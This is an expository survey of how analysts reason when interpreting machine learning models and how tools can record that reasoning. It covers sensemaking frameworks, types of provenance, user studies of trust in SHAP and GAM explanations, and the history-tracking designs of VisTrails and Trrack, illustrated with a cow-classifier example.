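# Interfaces that support analysts' reasoning and track provenance when interpreting machine learning models

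## What analysts do when they interpret a model, and what provenance means

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, so even the people who trained it cannot simply look up the rules it follows. Interpreting a model means finding out how it behaves and why. An analyst is the person who uses a tool to do this. She looks at many outputs, charts and experiments and eventually settles on a claim about the model. Analytic provenance is the history of the work behind that claim: the data she saw, the actions she took, the insights she reached and her reasons for them.

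Suppose an analyst is studying an image classifier, a model that labels photographs, in this case with the names of animals. Over two afternoons she concludes that it recognises cows largely by the grass behind them, and she adds one sentence and one picture to the team's slides. A month later, a colleague who is about to spend a week collecting new photographs because of that sentence asks how she knows. She remembers a heat map that highlighted the grass. She thinks she looked at about forty photographs, but they may have been the classifier's worst mistakes rather than a random sample. She also pasted a few cows onto a beach, and the label changed for most of them, but she kept none of those images, and the team has since retrained the classifier twice.

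Her conclusion may well be right, but the colleague cannot tell whether her sample was fair, rerun her test on the current version, or see which other explanations she considered and why she dropped them. For example, the cows on grass may have been photographed from closer up.

### The material

The classifier's outputs are the label and score it gives each photograph; a language model's output is text. Outputs are easy to collect, and they show that a model errs but not why. A data slice is a subset of the test cases that share a property, such as all photographs taken at night. To measure a suspected difference between slices, the analyst can compare the error rate for cows on grass with the rate for cows elsewhere.

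Her heat map came from an explanation method, a procedure for explaining a model's output, often by scoring how much each input feature (here, each pixel) influenced it. Two methods, or one method at two settings, can produce different maps for the same photograph, so a saved map should include a record of the method and settings that produced it.

She could also have examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. She might find one that is high whenever a photograph contains grass, but that would not show that the network uses it. To test that, she needs an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or activation made to see how the output changes. Pasting the cow onto a beach was an intervention, as setting the grass activation to zero would be.

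When language models carry out tasks, analysts also examine transcripts, the full records of the models' messages and tool calls. Transcripts can be very long, so analysts often start by using a judge, a language model that reads transcripts and labels them according to written criteria.

### Two accounts of the reasoning

Analysts rarely work through such material by eye alone. Visual analytics combines computation with interactive visual displays under a person's direction. *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues, 2018) describes a field in which machine learning is mostly a tool. For example, an algorithm groups ten thousand documents so that a person can explore them. When analysts study a model, they may well use a second algorithm to group the model's activations, and it helps to be clear about whether a claim concerns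 the model or the grouping algorithm.

These displays support sensemaking, the process of gathering and organising information, then forming and testing explanations of it. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) originally defined the term more narrowly, as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer task-specific questions. On this account, people change representations because a better one reduces the work. For example, an analyst might begin with a table of misclassified photographs sorted by animal and find that some mistakes fit no pattern in it. Russell and colleagues call such leftovers residue, and here they prompt her to add a column for each photograph's background.

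Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card built on this work in 2005 to produce the best-known model of the process. They studied intelligence analysts, who assemble reports about the world, by breaking down their tasks and having them think aloud. *Iceberg Sensemaking* (Berret and Munzner, 2022) lays out the model's stages, which the cow case can illustrate. The external sources are the whole test set with the classifier's scores. The analyst pulls a few hundred odd-looking photographs from these sources into a "shoebox", then extracts an evidence file of heat maps and notes from the shoebox. She arranges the evidence in a schema, an organised form that makes conclusions easier to draw, such as the table with its background column. She uses the schema to form a hypothesis, a claim about the classifier's behaviour that further evidence could contradict. The last stage is a presentation. She may have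 to go back at any stage. If a hypothesis has little support, for example, she returns to the evidence file and perhaps to the test set.

Pirolli and Card grouped these steps into two loops. In the foraging loop an analyst seeks, filters and extracts information; in the sensemaking loop she develops a mental model that fits the evidence. In *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, Rojo lists where they thought software could help most. While foraging, an analyst trades off scanning widely, narrowing the collection and reading closely. A tool can reduce the effort each takes, and the effort of the follow-up searches that a new hypothesis prompts. Later she is limited by her attention, because she can keep only so many hypotheses and pieces of evidence in mind, and a display can hold some of them for her. A tool can also steer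 her towards evidence that would distinguish between two hypotheses, which people tend to neglect.

Critics accept most of the model's stages but dispute their order. Endert and colleagues report the complaint that the model is still somewhat linear despite its loops, and that it describes how information moves more than how analysts think. It explains little about where a hypothesis comes from. Berret and Munzner object that the model introduces the schema halfway through, although analysts bring schemas with them and every dataset already contains one. Both kinds of schema matter in the cow case. The analyst probably thought of backgrounds because she had heard of other classifiers with that fault, and if whoever built the test set recorded the animal but not the scenery, there is no slice by background until she makes one. Berret and Munzner's argument is conceptual, supported by worked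 scenarios rather than an experiment, but it gives a reason to record what an analyst believed at the start. Other researchers have since built a sensemaking framework specifically for AI models.

The other account divides the labour between person and machine more explicitly. *Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics*, by Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues, places data, visualizations and computed models on the computer's side and a sequence of terms on the person's side. An action is a task that gets a distinct response from the system, such as drawing heat maps for the fifty photographs with the highest cow scores. A finding is an interesting observation, such as that the maps are bright on the grass, and at this stage it concerns only the maps. The absence of an expected pattern, such as brightness on the cow's head, is also a finding. The analyst has an insight when she interprets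 a finding in terms of the problem she cares about, for example "the classifier treats grass as evidence of a cow". For model interpretation, then, an insight is a statement about the model that an analyst draws from something observed.

Sacha and colleagues do not yet call this knowledge. An insight that rests on weak evidence goes back into the process as a hypothesis, and the analyst works out what should follow if it is true, for example that a cow on a beach should score lower. She then makes the pasted images and checks. The process has three loops. In the exploration loop, she alternates between actions and findings. In the verification loop, she steers that exploration towards whatever would confirm or refute a hypothesis. In the knowledge generation loop, she decides which insights she trusts, which shapes what she suspects next. Several of these loops can run at once, since analysts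 seldom finish one question before starting another.

The definition of a finding depends heavily on the word "interesting". Andrienko, Lammarsch and colleagues (2018) point out in *Viewing Visual Analytics as Model Building* that an observation is interesting only relative to a goal. An analyst looking for background effects will note the bright grass but may pass over a bright watermark in the corner. Her list of findings is therefore hard to judge without knowing what she was looking for.

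Berret and Munzner also criticize the top level, knowledge, because Sacha and colleagues define it only as "justified belief". The definition is philosophically thin, but Sacha and colleagues draw a practical consequence from it. How far to trust a conclusion depends on the quality of the evidence and how the analyst collected it, so assessing the conclusion requires a critical review of the entire analysis, starting with data collection. The tools they inspected varied in how well they supported such a review. Jigsaw, a system for exploring document collections, let users bookmark and annotate views, but it had no built-in way to represent findings or hypotheses, and users had to connect the two by hand. Sacha and colleagues based this assessment on their own examination of the software, without a user study.

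### What a record can contain, and what it is for

Reviewing an entire analysis requires a record of it, but researchers use the word provenance for different kinds of record. People who run scientific simulations usually mean the sequence of computations, while others mean the history of hypotheses and insights. Ragan, Endert and colleagues coded fifty papers to clarify these meanings and identified five types of provenance in *Characterizing Provenance in Visualization and Data Analysis*. The papers they coded come from visualization and data science at large, so the examples below apply the framework to a classifier.

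| Type | What it is a history of | Example from the cow classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Changes to the data, and the computations that made them | The analyst removed duplicate photographs and shrank the rest before running the classifier |
| Visualization | The views on screen and their settings | The heat map of one cow in a field, with its colour scale and explanation method |
| Interaction | The commands the analyst gave | She filtered to "cow", sorted by score, opened forty photographs and pasted six cows onto a beach |
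| Insight | Hypotheses, insights and other conclusions | "Grass behind the animal raises the cow score" |
| Rationale | Intentions and reasoning | She chose a beach because sand differs from grass in both colour and texture |

Ragan and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap, and it is hard to record one without capturing some of another. The distinction between interaction and rationale matters most in practice, because software can observe a click but not the intention behind it. A tool can usually log data, views and commands automatically, but someone still has to choose the level of detail. A log of every mouse position is complete but nearly useless, while a log of only saved charts may omit the filter that produced the result.

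Insights and rationale generally have to come from the analyst, through notes or thinking aloud. Rationale is harder to record than insights because analysts reason continuously and would get little else done if they kept stopping to write. Ragan and colleagues therefore doubt that a complete record of rationale is possible, but some of it can be recovered afterwards. They cite a study by Wenwen Dou and colleagues in which a significant part of participants' reasoning could be inferred from logs of events and interactions, though the participants were analysing ordinary data rather than a model. In Ragan and colleagues' own experience, such inference works best when an analysis follows a normal course, and notes are most needed where it departs from one. In the cow example, the time to ask the analyst for a note would be when she stops using heat maps and starts pasting animals onto beaches.

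Ragan and colleagues also sort provenance by purpose, and the six purposes call for different parts of the record.

Recall helps the analyst remember her own work. When she returns after two weeks on another project, she needs to see that she has tested grass and sand but not snow. In replication, the colleague repeats her beach test to verify it or to run it on the retrained classifier, so he needs the images and exact settings more than her thoughts. Action recovery means undoing actions and branching from earlier states. If the analyst regrets filtering out all the night photographs, she wants the earlier state back without losing what she has done since. To support this, some tools store the history as a provenance graph, whose nodes are states of an analysis and whose edges are the actions that led from one state to the next.

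Collaborative communication is between people working on the same analysis. A second analyst who takes over the cow question needs to know the open hypotheses and the dead ends, or he will repeat the failed work. Presentation is for people outside the analysis, such as a manager who must decide whether to release the classifier and wants to get quickly from a claim to a few photographs that support it. In meta-analysis, analysts use the record to study their own methods. A team that reviewed twenty finished investigations might discover that its members usually stop testing as soon as a heat map supports their hypothesis.

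Most of the fifty papers emphasised recall. Few concentrated on presentation or meta-analysis, and even fewer did so for rationale. Yet to answer the colleague's "how do you know?", an analyst has to present their rationale to someone who was not there. Ragan and colleagues recommend that the makers of any provenance tool state which information it records directly, which a reader could infer, and which it may miss.

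### The history of the model and the history of the conclusion

Engineers often use "provenance" in another sense, to mean where the model came from. That record covers the training data, the code and settings of each training run, and the order of the versions. The colleague could use it to find out which photographs went into the current classifier, but even a complete record would not include the analyst's reasons for what she believes about grass.

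The analyst could just as easily make the opposite mistake and save every heat map and every pasted cow without noting which version of the classifier she used. Nobody could then tell which model her evidence was about. An insight record is a saved insight with links to the evidence, model version and settings behind it, so the version connects her analysis history to the model's training history. Suppose her record is for version 3, and the training history shows that version 4 added two thousand photographs of cows on sand. Her colleague then knows that he should repeat the beach test before he collects anything. He can also check the training history to see whether her forty photographs were among the training examples. If they were, they are a poor guide to how the classifier treats new photographs.

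Crisan, Kotthoff and colleagues report in *Human-Centered Approaches for Provenance in Automated Data Science* on a week-long seminar held in September 2023. Participants noticed that visualization researchers care more about interactions, while industry cares more about data quality, model performance and governance. A working group separated provenance about the user from provenance about the system or model, and stated that no tool at the time combined a model's provenance with a record of interactions. Ten specialists reached this judgement through discussion, without a systematic survey.

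## How analysts reason about a model's behaviour, and where they go wrong

No tool can record everything an analyst does, so designers have to decide which steps matter most. The best way to decide is to watch people interpret real models. The accounts of reasoning described so far came from work on documents and datasets. In *What Did My AI Learn?* (2023), Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues found no general theory of how people work out what a model has learned, and derived one by treating the task as a form of sensemaking.

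### From outputs to a tested claim

*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a four-step framework in which an analyst collects instances (single inputs, such as one photograph) and the model's outputs for them, generates schemas, generates hypotheses and assesses those hypotheses.

Suppose the analyst from the cow example moves on to a captioning model, which writes a sentence describing a photograph. She runs it on two hundred photographs, reads the captions, and groups those that seem to belong together. These groups are her schemas. One group holds captions that mention a field where the photograph has none. Most of the photographs in that group contain a cow, so she hypothesises that the model adds a field whenever it detects a cow. To assess this hypothesis, she runs the model on new photographs of cows in barns and on roads. If most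 of the new captions leave out the field, she narrows the hypothesis or drops it, and goes back to her groups.

Pirolli and Card's intelligence analysts went through similar stages, but they depended on whatever reports they could find. Someone studying a model can usually produce fresh evidence by running it on a new input, and doing so makes the fourth step much stronger. The tool in *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* runs several models on the same inputs and automatically groups the inputs by matching predictions. The analyst forms hypotheses from how the groups overlap, then checks them against the instances' attributes. This fits the framework, but if the analyst checks only the instances that suggested a pattern, those instances will tend to show it again.

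Cabrera and colleagues used the framework to design AIFinnity, a system for analysing models that work with images and text. Ten data scientists then used it to pick an image captioning model, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers found that the tool's workflow reflected the participants' mental processes, and that participants discovered and validated diverse behaviours with it. But all ten worked in a tool built around the four steps, so the study provides little evidence of whether they would have followed those steps without it, especially the last one.

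*Designing for Friction* (Mohammadzadeh, 2026) describes a captioning tool in which the user uploads her own photographs and paints over part of one with a brush. The model writes a new caption, which she compares with the old one. She can drag each photograph and its caption onto a large canvas as a card, cluster the cards, and attach sticky notes with her observations and hypotheses.

The choice of tool also affects what people find. For *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026) had 60 participants check a captioning model for gender bias, each with one of three interfaces: a baseline, a tool for masking parts of an image, or a tool for filtering captions by their text. They report that the interface shaped what participants noticed and how they interpreted the model's behaviour. The masking tool allowed detailed tests of visual cues,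 while the filter revealed broader asymmetries in gendered language. Two careful people could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and a colleague reading their notes would need to know which tool each had used.

### Reading an explanation, and believing it

Much interpretation work relies on charts from explanation methods. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) studied how data scientists use these charts with *Gamut*, a design probe, which is a working prototype given to people mainly to learn about their needs and habits. The team first interviewed nine machine learning researchers and practitioners about the questions a person should be able to ask of a model, such as which features led to a house's predicted price and how that price would change if the house had an extra bedroom.

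They built Gamut for one class of model, the generalized additive model or GAM. An ordinary linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A GAM replaces each weight with a curve:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is a constant starting value, and each f gives the contribution of one feature. That contribution may rise, level off and fall again as the feature's value increases. Because the contributions add up, anyone who can read a line chart can inspect the model one feature at a time.

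Gamut presents a GAM in three linked views. The first shows a curve for each feature, with a histogram below it of how much data supports each part of the curve. The second breaks a single prediction into each feature's contribution, and the third is a table of the raw data. In the researchers' example, the model predicted almost identical prices for two houses, $190,606 and $188,620. An analyst who looked only at these predictions would have missed that the quality rating added $22,295 to the first house's price but took $14,340 off the second's, a difference that other features must have offset.

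Twelve professional data scientists at a large technology company took part, half of whom had only a year's experience of machine learning. Each spent 90 minutes with the researchers and explored two models. Before opening a model, they had five minutes to form their own hypotheses about it. They gave four broad reasons for interpreting models: forming hypotheses, understanding the data, explaining results to other people, and building better models. Many said they use models to gain insight into large datasets. This complicates any record of their insights, because "older houses cost less" might be a claim about the model, the dataset or the housing market.

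All twelve participants moved between global explanations, which cover the model as a whole, and local ones, which cover a single prediction. Novices leaned towards local explanations, and more expert participants used global ones more often. The most expert combined the two. One participant noticed in a local chart that the many small contributions at the end added up to a sizeable share of the prediction, which people would miss if they considered only the top few features, as is common. Participants also changed feature values to see how the prediction changed, often as a sanity check.

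All the participants answered every question about the models. But Hohman and colleagues also saw participants use a model to confirm what they already believed, and rationalise explanations without first asking whether the explanations were correct. The researchers did not measure how often this happened.

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about trouble they ran into in everyday work, and identified six common problems. They then built these problems into a task based on the 1994 US census, in which a model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists worked through the task in a contextual inquiry, where researchers watched them explore the data and model in a realistic setting, a computational notebook. Six participants used a GAM with its charts. The other five used SHAP, an explanation method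 that divides the credit for each prediction among the features, with a more complex model of similar accuracy.

| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | For 10% of the high earners, the researchers replaced age with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A question asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
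| Duplicate categories | Federal workers appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours fell into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | A question asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more testing counted as noticing, but a typical participant still caught only two or three of the six. The questions came closest to revealing the two that most participants caught. To catch the other four, participants had to distrust an ordinary chart. Yet on average they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

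The planted ages show how the mistake happens. The chart's sharp spike at 38 accurately reflected the model, which had learned to favour that age, but the chart could not show that the researchers had created the spike by tampering with the data. One participant said the explanation was clear and decided that it made sense, without knowing why. Another ran a statistical test on the ages and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the test and SHAP both depended on the same altered data, so their agreement was no evidence that the data was sound.

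Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two others largely gave up on theirs because the explanations lacked the content or clarity they expected. Scores on a trust questionnaire hardly changed over the session, so the finding of over-trust comes from what participants said and missed. Eleven people are too few to estimate how common over-trust is.

Kaur and colleagues analysed survey responses from 197 people with machine learning experience, who saw charts from the same task but could not explore the data. Each person saw either the GAM or the SHAP charts. About half saw manipulated versions, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

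People who saw GAM charts read values more accurately and found the task less demanding than those who saw SHAP charts, but very few in either group could explain what the numbers meant. For explanations of single predictions, 5.6% of participants correctly described the score axis and 54.6% did not understand it at all. For global explanations, 1.9% were correct and 48% had no understanding, and for charts of single features, 1.9% were correct and 47.6% had no understanding. Most of the rest gave a partial answer or repeated the axis title. Participants who misunderstood the scores often mistook them for the true labels or the model's predictions.

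These percentages come from written answers in a 44-minute survey, and someone who only copied out an axis title may have understood more than they wrote. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge difficulty separating a general grasp of a chart from an understanding of its scores. Still, about half the participants gave wrong descriptions, which impatience alone doesn't explain very well.

People who saw the manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, which Kaur and colleagues found reassuring. But the models were the same in both conditions, and only the charts were false. Confidence in the explanations did not differ, so participants seem to have blamed the model for a fault in the chart. The manipulation also did not change how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all conditions, only 18.3% rated readiness as low and 14.2% were neutral.

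Experience helped somewhat, as more experienced participants read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings, though this analysis was unplanned. The paper describes experience as strongly related to lower confidence in the explanations and the model, but the correlations are only −0.17 and −0.27. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in a manipulated chart.

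In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied how 12 experts and 11 novices used SHAP to examine a model and data about Titanic passengers. Experts began with hypotheses and used SHAP selectively, while novices tended to let its charts guide their exploration, which encouraged flexible learning but risked over-reliance. The novices nevertheless scored higher on ten questions afterwards (80.9% against 74.2%), probably because they went through the charts more thoroughly, though in groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Both groups were very confident, averaging about 6 out of 7.

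### Work shared between roles

These studies mostly gave one person one tool. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that, in companies, several people with different knowledge usually contribute to an interpretation. They describe three roles. Model builders design and test the model. Model breakers know enough about the subject, the product or the law to find faults in the model, but may know little about machine learning. Model consumers, such as doctors or loan officers, use its outputs. One person can have more than one role.

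They start working together before a model exists. A builder at a bank may review possible features with business analysts, who know what should drive the outcome, and then write a document with the compliance team to justify each feature. During testing, builders and breakers agree on cases that the model must get right. Builders also compare many versions of a model, but interviewees had no established method for doing this. After deployment, a strange prediction may come from the software around the model rather than the model itself. One interviewee had reused an earlier model's parameters on a data scientist's advice and then could not tell which of the two was at fault.

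Hong and colleagues conclude that much of this work consists of comparing mental models, which are people's ideas of how something behaves. If a model's builder and a doctor disagree about a prediction, either of them could be wrong, or the machine learning model could be. One interviewee called his clients' firmly held but false expectations "superstitions". Another could test expectations by building them into the model. Her team could require, for instance, that a higher exam score never lowered an applicant's result. If that requirement greatly reduced accuracy, either the expectation was wrong or something was odd in the data, and she wanted better tools to find out which.

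Builders also struggled to work out what other people did not know. A ranking of 200 features was no use to doctors who always looked at the same five things. The explanation methods were not always stable enough to share with others. One interviewee used LIME, which explains single predictions, and got very different results depending on the features he used and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

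Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine learning engineers, so the study's account of breakers and consumers comes largely from builders. However, separate interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text data produced similar findings. Their tasks varied, but *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports that they faced nearly identical challenges, which arose partly from the social nature of the investigations.

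### Settling for a plausible account

Better charts may not be enough to prevent these errors. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have concentrated on improving explanations and neglected the people who receive them. They draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who used "sensemaking" more broadly than Russell and colleagues did. For Weick, it covers how people give meaning to events, especially surprising ones, and it depends on their identity, social setting and the cues they notice.

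His most relevant claim is that people look for plausibility rather than accuracy. Once they have an account good enough to let them get on with their work, they seldom look for a better one. *Sensible AI* illustrates this with a radiologist who uses a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A heat map highlights parts of the lungs, which seems sensible, but also markings near the edge of the image that reflect how the X-ray was taken. The classifier has learned to use these markings as a shortcut, but the radiologist might instead suppose that the patient was coughing and could not keep still, and accept the prediction.

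A second claim is that showing the heat map immediately leaves the radiologist with no reason to work out what the classifier ought to be looking at, and makes it easier to come up with an explanation for whatever the map highlights. At one hospital described in Hong and colleagues' interviews, people already read a case before seeing the computer's recommendation, so that it would not bias them.

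The evidence for this is indirect. The radiologist is an invented example, although other researchers did find classifiers that relied on such markings. *Sensible AI* presents no new data from users and relies on Weick's theory and earlier experiments, including the 2020 study of SHAP and GAMs, which has the same first author. That study fits the argument fairly well, since participants readily found reasons to accept the spike at 38. But they were doing an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake, and people accountable for a model might check more carefully. An experiment that varied the stakes, or when the explanation appeared, would help to separate these possibilities.

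Most of these studies predate current language models, and the newer ones concern captions and a table of passengers. The 2026 work again finds that novices risk relying too heavily on SHAP's charts and that the interface influences what people notice. The studies leave open whether researchers who read long transcripts or alter activations make the same mistakes at the same rate. There is some reason to worry, because a transcript often includes the model's own account of what it was doing, so the analyst starts with a plausible explanation that she did not have to come up with herself.

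### What these errors require of an interface

An interface should explain what a score means next to the score itself. Most participants in the 2020 study could not say what the numbers were, even though they had a tutorial that explained them. A short statement such as "this feature raised the predicted price by $22,295" would probably help more than an axis labelled "SHAP value". A chart should also be saved with its method, settings and random seed, so that a colleague can check whether a different seed gives the same picture.

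The analyst also needs to get quickly from a chart to the data behind it. Someone who could click on the spike at 38 and see hundreds of people with exactly the average age would have a fair chance of guessing what had happened. The interface should also show which data each chart used, because agreement between two charts means little if both depend on the same faulty data.

To discourage analysts from accepting the first plausible story, a tool could have them record what they expect before it shows an explanation. It could then offer inputs that might prove them wrong, such as cases with similar features but different predictions. *Sensible AI* suggests several prompts of this kind but does not test them. They would take time, so it seems best to use them only for claims that someone will act on.

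The record should also include analysts' doubts. Many survey participants had little confidence in the model but still considered it ready to deploy. If an analyst could mark the spike as unexplained, and that mark stayed attached to her conclusion, whoever decided on deployment would at least have to look at it. A doctor or an auditor should also be able to comment on a particular case in the same record without attending a meeting. Hong and colleagues' interviewees found such feedback valuable but hard to arrange, and none mentioned having a tool for collecting it.

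## Capturing the history of an analysis

The cow analyst's tool could have saved much of what she lost, though not her reasons, because it processes every command she gives and every setting that results. A tool can record this history in two basic ways. It can keep an action log, which lists the commands in order so that the tool can replay them. It can also save states, each of which holds everything needed to restore the screen, such as the current filter, the selected photograph and the explanation method.

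Suppose an analyst filters to "cow", sorts by score and opens a heat map. An action log would contain three short entries. A state-based history would contain three states, and the last would include the filter, the sort order and the heat map's settings.

The choice matters more once the team retrains the classifier. If her colleague wants to repeat her test on version 4, he can replay the log and get version 4's heat map. To see what she saw, he needs a state that includes the old heat map, or at least the version number and a copy of version 3 to run. *A Graphical Workflow Exploration Environment For Visual Analytics* (2022) describes a similar need in genome research. Two analysts who worked with the researchers for ten months often had to return to an old analysis after colleagues suggested a different algorithm. They needed to review old states and to edit and rerun old actions, so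 the resulting tool keeps both.

### A click, an undo and a branch

VisTrails, a system from the University of Utah, takes the first approach. Scientists use it to build workflows, chains of computing steps that turn data into results such as images. Scheidegger, Koop and Santos (2007) argued that earlier workflow systems worked well for automating repetitive tasks but poorly for exploration, where a scientist creates many related workflows. VisTrails therefore records how the workflow itself changes.

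It stores this history as a tree. Each node is a version of the workflow, and each edge is the action that turned the parent version into the child. VisTrails can rebuild any version from the actions that lead to it, starting with an empty workflow. Slides from the University of Utah (2006) write a version that is three actions from the start as

x₃ ∘ x₂ ∘ x₁ ∘ Ø

Here Ø is the empty workflow and the actions apply from right to left, so x₁ comes first.

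The cow analyst might start with a workflow that loads photographs and runs the classifier. When she adds a step that draws heat maps, the tree gains an edge for that action and a node for the new version. If she undoes the step, she returns to the parent node, but the child stays in the tree. If she then adds a different explanation method, the parent gains a second child and the history branches. A simple undo list would lose the heat map step at this point, because it discards undone steps as soon as the user does something new.

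She can also compare the two branches in a VisTrails view that uses orange or blue for steps found in only one version and light grey for changed parameters. If two heat maps were puzzlingly different, she could use this view to find, for example, that their workflows differed only in the random seed. The software is old, but the VisTrails project reports that development has resumed, with a complete rewrite in the programming language Julia.

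*Trrack*, by Cutler, Gadhave and Lex, takes the second approach. It is a library that developers can add to web-based visualizations. The developer first defines a state that fully describes the application, then attaches small functions called observers to parts of that state. When the analyst clicks to show only night photographs, the application creates an action and applies it. Trrack adds a node with the changed state to its provenance graph and calls the observer for the filter, which redraws the chart.

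When an analyst presses undo, Trrack makes the parent node current and calls the observers again with the parent's state, so the developer doesn't have to write a reverse version of each command. The analyst can also jump to any older node by clicking it in a companion display. Her next action then attaches a new node there, starting a branch.

Trrack also encodes the current state in the page's URL, so she could send her colleague a link to the exact view behind her claim. The link captures only that state, so the developer has to export the graph or connect a database to share the path that led there.

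Cutler and colleagues note that the creators of two chart-building tools reported that users explored less without undo, which suggests that undo affects the analysis itself. They have used Trrack in several projects, including a crowd-sourced evaluation with 128 participants, but in their paper they do not test whether the history helps people do better analyses.

### The cost of storage

Suppose an analyst performs 400 actions in an afternoon and the tool's state takes up 50 KB. Saving a full snapshot after every action would take 400 × 50 KB, or 20 MB. Most actions change little of the state, so the tool can instead save a full snapshot every 20 actions and only the differences in between. If each difference takes 0.5 KB, the 20 snapshots (1,000 KB) and 380 differences (190 KB) take about 1.2 MB in total. To restore a state, the tool loads the last snapshot before it and applies at most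 19 differences in order.

An action log is even smaller, at 80 KB for 400 entries of 0.2 KB each. But if 30 of those actions each ran the classifier for ten seconds, replaying the whole log would take at least five minutes. Some action-based systems occasionally save a state to shorten the replay.

Trrack calculates each difference from the last full snapshot rather than from the previous state, so it needs only one difference to restore any state. However, the differences grow as more of the state changes. In the example, if every action changed a new part of the state, the nineteenth difference after a snapshot would take up 9.5 KB and the total would be 2.9 MB.

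| What the tool saves | Space for 400 actions | Work to restore a state |
|---|---|---|
| A full snapshot every time | 20 MB | Load one snapshot |
| A snapshot every 20 actions, with differences from the previous state | About 1.2 MB | Load one snapshot and apply up to 19 differences |
| A snapshot every 20 actions, with differences from that snapshot | About 1.2 to 2.9 MB | Load one snapshot and apply at most one difference |
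| Actions only | 80 KB | Replay up to 400 actions |

Trrack saves a new snapshot once enough parts of the state have changed, rather than at a fixed interval. Cutler and colleagues leave the best frequency as an open question. One analyst with a laptop can easily store even 20 MB. Saving space matters more when a browser allows only a few megabytes or a team keeps hundreds of sessions.

These figures exclude the photographs, the heat maps and the classifier. A 50 KB state can only refer to them, for instance by file name and version number. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Trrack was not built to track changes to datasets. Storing each new dataset in the graph makes the graph very large, while storing it in a separate file creates a link that can easily break. If someone replaces the file, the tool may restore the analyst's settings but apply them to the wrong data. Activations raise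 the same problem on a larger scale.

Cutler and colleagues also argue that saved states are easier to study outside the original application. An exported action may refer to a function that exists only in the tool's code, whereas a state such as "filter: night" can be understood by itself. Developers can use either approach, since *The Provenance Tracking Library* lists support for action-based tracking in version 2 of Trrack.

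### Which events to record

In Trrack, the developer decides what counts as an action. If the analyst rests her mouse on a photograph and the tool highlights it, she does not expect undo to reverse the highlight, but a researcher studying her work might want to know that she paused over the watermark. Developers can label such actions as ephemeral, which keeps them in the graph but makes undo skip them.

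For someone interpreting a classifier, a reasonable minimum would be to record every event that changes the inputs, the model version, the explanation settings or the evidence on screen. That log might still have hundreds of entries, most of them minor. In *ModelSpace*, Brown, Yarlagadda and colleagues study tools that learn from their users, and treat each update of the tool's internal model as the meaningful step. However, people steer these models while exploring data and are not trying to interpret the models' behaviour.

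One of these tools, Dis-Function, displays data as points on a plane. The user drags points closer together or further apart, and the tool adjusts the weight it gives to each feature and redraws the display. The weights after each update form a vector, a list of numbers. ModelSpace extracts these vectors from the logs and draws each one as a dot. It positions the dots by multidimensional scaling, a method that keeps the distances between dots as close as possible to the distances between vectors:

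‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ ≈ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

In this formula, θᵢ and θⱼ are two weight vectors, and pᵢ and pⱼ are the positions of their dots. Dots that are close together therefore usually represent similar models. A line joins each person's dots in order, with notes on what the person did between updates. After an undo, a curved line leads back to the previous dot.

In the first case study, Brown and colleagues used logs from ten engineering students who had worked with Dis-Function on data about 178 wines. The data contained 13 chemical features and ten random noise features, and the students had to move the points so that wines of the same type grouped together. The most accurate models clustered in one region of the plot. All the students moved towards more accurate models, but some passed their best model and finished with a worse one. They could not have known this because the tool did not show them accuracy.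 The noise features lost most of their importance after the first few updates.

The second case study used Doc-Function, a similar tool for text. Thirteen people at a national laboratory had rearranged keywords to search 49 documents for a fictitious terrorist plot. The five interns' paths went in a different direction from everyone else's, and the interns ran fewer searches and opened fewer documents. Overall, participants opened more documents at the start than near the end.

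Such patterns are hard to see in raw logs. ModelSpace could also help a manager notice that a whole team is exploring the same few ideas. But Brown and colleagues found the patterns themselves by exploring data from earlier experiments, and no group they compared had more than five people. A two-dimensional plot also distorts some of the distances.

Their criterion for a meaningful step does not transfer directly to model interpretation. The cow classifier stayed the same while the analyst examined it, so a history of model updates would contain nothing from her two afternoons. The closest equivalent to a meaningful step would probably be each new test she ran, such as pasting a cow onto a beach.

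### Branching from a conversation

Replaying an analysis is unreliable when the analyst asked a language model for charts in ordinary English, because the model may produce a different chart when a tool resends the saved conversation. *RaivenTracks* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by saving the model's output.

RaivenTracks extends Raiven, in which a language model translates each request into a specification, a short formal description of the chart. A conventional program then compiles the specification into the chart without using the language model again. Each time the user runs a specification, RaivenTracks adds it to a version tree as a new node, or returns to the existing node if the tree already contains the same specification. Each node also holds a copy of the chat, the display settings and an automatic label based on the request. When the user restores a node, the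 tool compiles the saved specification again.

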